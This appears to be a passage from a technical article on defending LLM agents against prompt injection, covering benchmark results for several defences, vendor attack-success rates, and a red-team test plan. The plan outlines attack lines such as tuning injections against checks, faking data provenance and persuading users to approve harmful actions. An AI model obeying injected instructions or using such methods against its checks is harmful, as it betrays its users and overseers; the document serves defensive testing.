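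AgentDyn has 60 tasks and 560 security cases in shopping, software projects and daily life. The tasks take about seven steps and involve three applications on average, and all require replanning. Each contains at least one instruction from outside that the agent has to follow, such as a request to log in before paying. Injections appear only where a stranger could really put them, for example in an advertisement on a web page but not in the page owner's text.

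The table gives percentages for agents using GPT-4o, except Meta SecAlign, which is itself a model.

| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3 | 55.5 | 37.8 |
| CaMeL | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Progent | 6.7 | 5.8 | 1.7 |
| DRIFT | 30.0 | 27.1 | 0.8 |
| PIGuard | 10.0 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| Meta SecAlign | 55.0 | 53.4 | 9.0 |

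CaMeL completed no tasks with any of the four models tested. Progent did best with Gemini 2.5 Pro, completing 25% of tasks. Li and colleagues found that Progent struggled to choose permissions from a large set of tools, and that its mistakes accumulated until it blocked almost everything useful.

AgentDyn concludes that nearly all existing defences are far from ready for real use, but its evidence supports a narrower claim. Every task in the benchmark is one that a fixed plan rules out, so CaMeL's score of zero confirms a known limit but doesn't show how common such tasks are in an office. The agents also had instructions to finish without asking the user for confirmation. The ten defences tested did not include FIDES, which can reveal short answers to its planner, or PRUDENTIA, which can ask for an endorsement.

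Li and colleagues consider training, as in Meta SecAlign, the more practical approach. Meta SecAlign has the best balance in the table, but the tests used fixed attacks, and adaptive attacks had already succeeded against this model 96% of the time.

### Whether better-trained models make this unnecessary

Models have become much harder to hijack since Claude Opus 4.5. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported attack success rates as high as 92% against some of that model's competitors. In a test by the security company Gray Swan, 2.0% of attacks on Claude Opus 5, released in 2026, succeeded within 15 attempts, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. Anthropic describes Claude Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model yet on an external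 injection benchmark.

OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.6, since superseded, are also low. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives an August 2026 success rate of about 0.05% for direct attacks by a user on Sol, the largest version. The rates were higher, at 2.94% to 3.77% depending on the version, for instructions hidden in emails, files and tool results, which are the attacks that matter for an agent reading a stranger's mail.

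If a model resists nearly every injection, a design that halves the number of completed tasks is probably not worth using for a low-stakes assistant that can't spend money or send mail. But there are several reasons to keep the checks for agents that can do serious harm.

Newer models resist attacks better, but resistance still varies so much with the setting that a score from one is a poor guide to another. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6, tested in February 2026, resisted all attacks in a restricted coding environment over 200 attempts. When the same model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. The chance that at least one attack succeeded within 200 attempts was 78.6%, or 57.1% with Anthropic's additional safeguards.

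Published scores are also hard to compare. In mid-2026, VentureBeat found that Anthropic reported results for four settings and for repeated attempts, OpenAI gave one score for one setting, and Google published no scores for injection. Even a perfect score does not show that every attack will fail. If the 129 browser scenarios were a random sample of all attacks, zero successful attacks would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%. The scenarios are not a random sample, because real attackers look for cases the developer missed.

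The architecture also reduces task completion less when the model is better. FIDES lost far less with o1 than with GPT-4o, and PRUDENTIA also improved with newer models. A stronger planner makes fewer mistakes with variables and needs fewer approvals, which weakens the case against policy checks. But when a task's next step depends on untrusted text, a policy refuses the call however capable the planner is, and a well-trained model may be the main protection available.

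### A test plan for a reader's own system

Benchmark scores for other agents are of limited use to a team deciding whether to release its own. The team needs tests built from its own tools, policies and requests.

1. **Collect realistic tasks.** Take them from real requests if possible, and sort them by how much the user leaves open. An assistant that mostly handles requests like the Project X summary will give very different results from one that works through to-do lists. Include some tasks where the agent ought to follow an instruction it finds.
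2. **Write goals for the attacker.** Cover every sink, and include goals that need only the calls a normal plan already makes, such as sending the summary to the wrong person. Count these separately, as Garby and colleagues did, because they are the ones that test the policy. Add goals that no label can detect, such as a false statement in the summary.
3. **Tell the attacker everything.** The attacker should have the source code, prompts, labels and policies. Narisetty and colleagues suggest four lines of attack: tuning the injection against the deployed checks, faking where data came from, persuading the user to approve something harmful, and learning secrets from the system's refusals. Run an automatic attacker first and then use people, who still find attacks that programs miss. Report success after 1, 10 and 100 attempts.
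4. **Assume the model has failed.** Replace the output of any model that has read hostile text with whatever the attacker would want it to be. Zhou and colleagues did this when their models resisted every ordinary attack. It tests the checks themselves, and the result will not go out of date when the model changes.
5. **Compare four versions of the agent.** All four should use the same model and the same rules about asking the user.

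| Version | Example from FIDES with GPT-4o (tasks completed, %) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, checks off | 84.3 |
| Ordinary agent, checks on | 41.9 |
| New design, checks off | 60.6 |
| New design, checks on | 50.0 |

The first and third rows show what the new design loses by itself, and the second and fourth show what it gains once the policy is in force. A team that tested only the first and last configurations would see a large loss and not know whether to change the design, the policy or the model.

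For each version, the team should record the tasks completed with and without attacks, the attacks that succeeded, and the tokens, model calls and time used. It should also count how often a person has to approve something, using the measures from Kolluri and colleagues. A person should read a sample of the successes and failures, since automatic checks misjudge both. The team should hide some tasks and attacks from whoever writes the policies until the end.

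The number of different scenarios matters more than the number of times each is repeated. If no attack succeeds in n independent scenarios, the true success rate could be as high as about 3/n, at the 95% confidence level. A claim that fewer than 1% of attacks succeed therefore needs about 300 different scenarios with no successful attacks. Running 30 scenarios ten times each would not be enough, because an attack that fails once against a fixed rule will usually fail the other nine times too.
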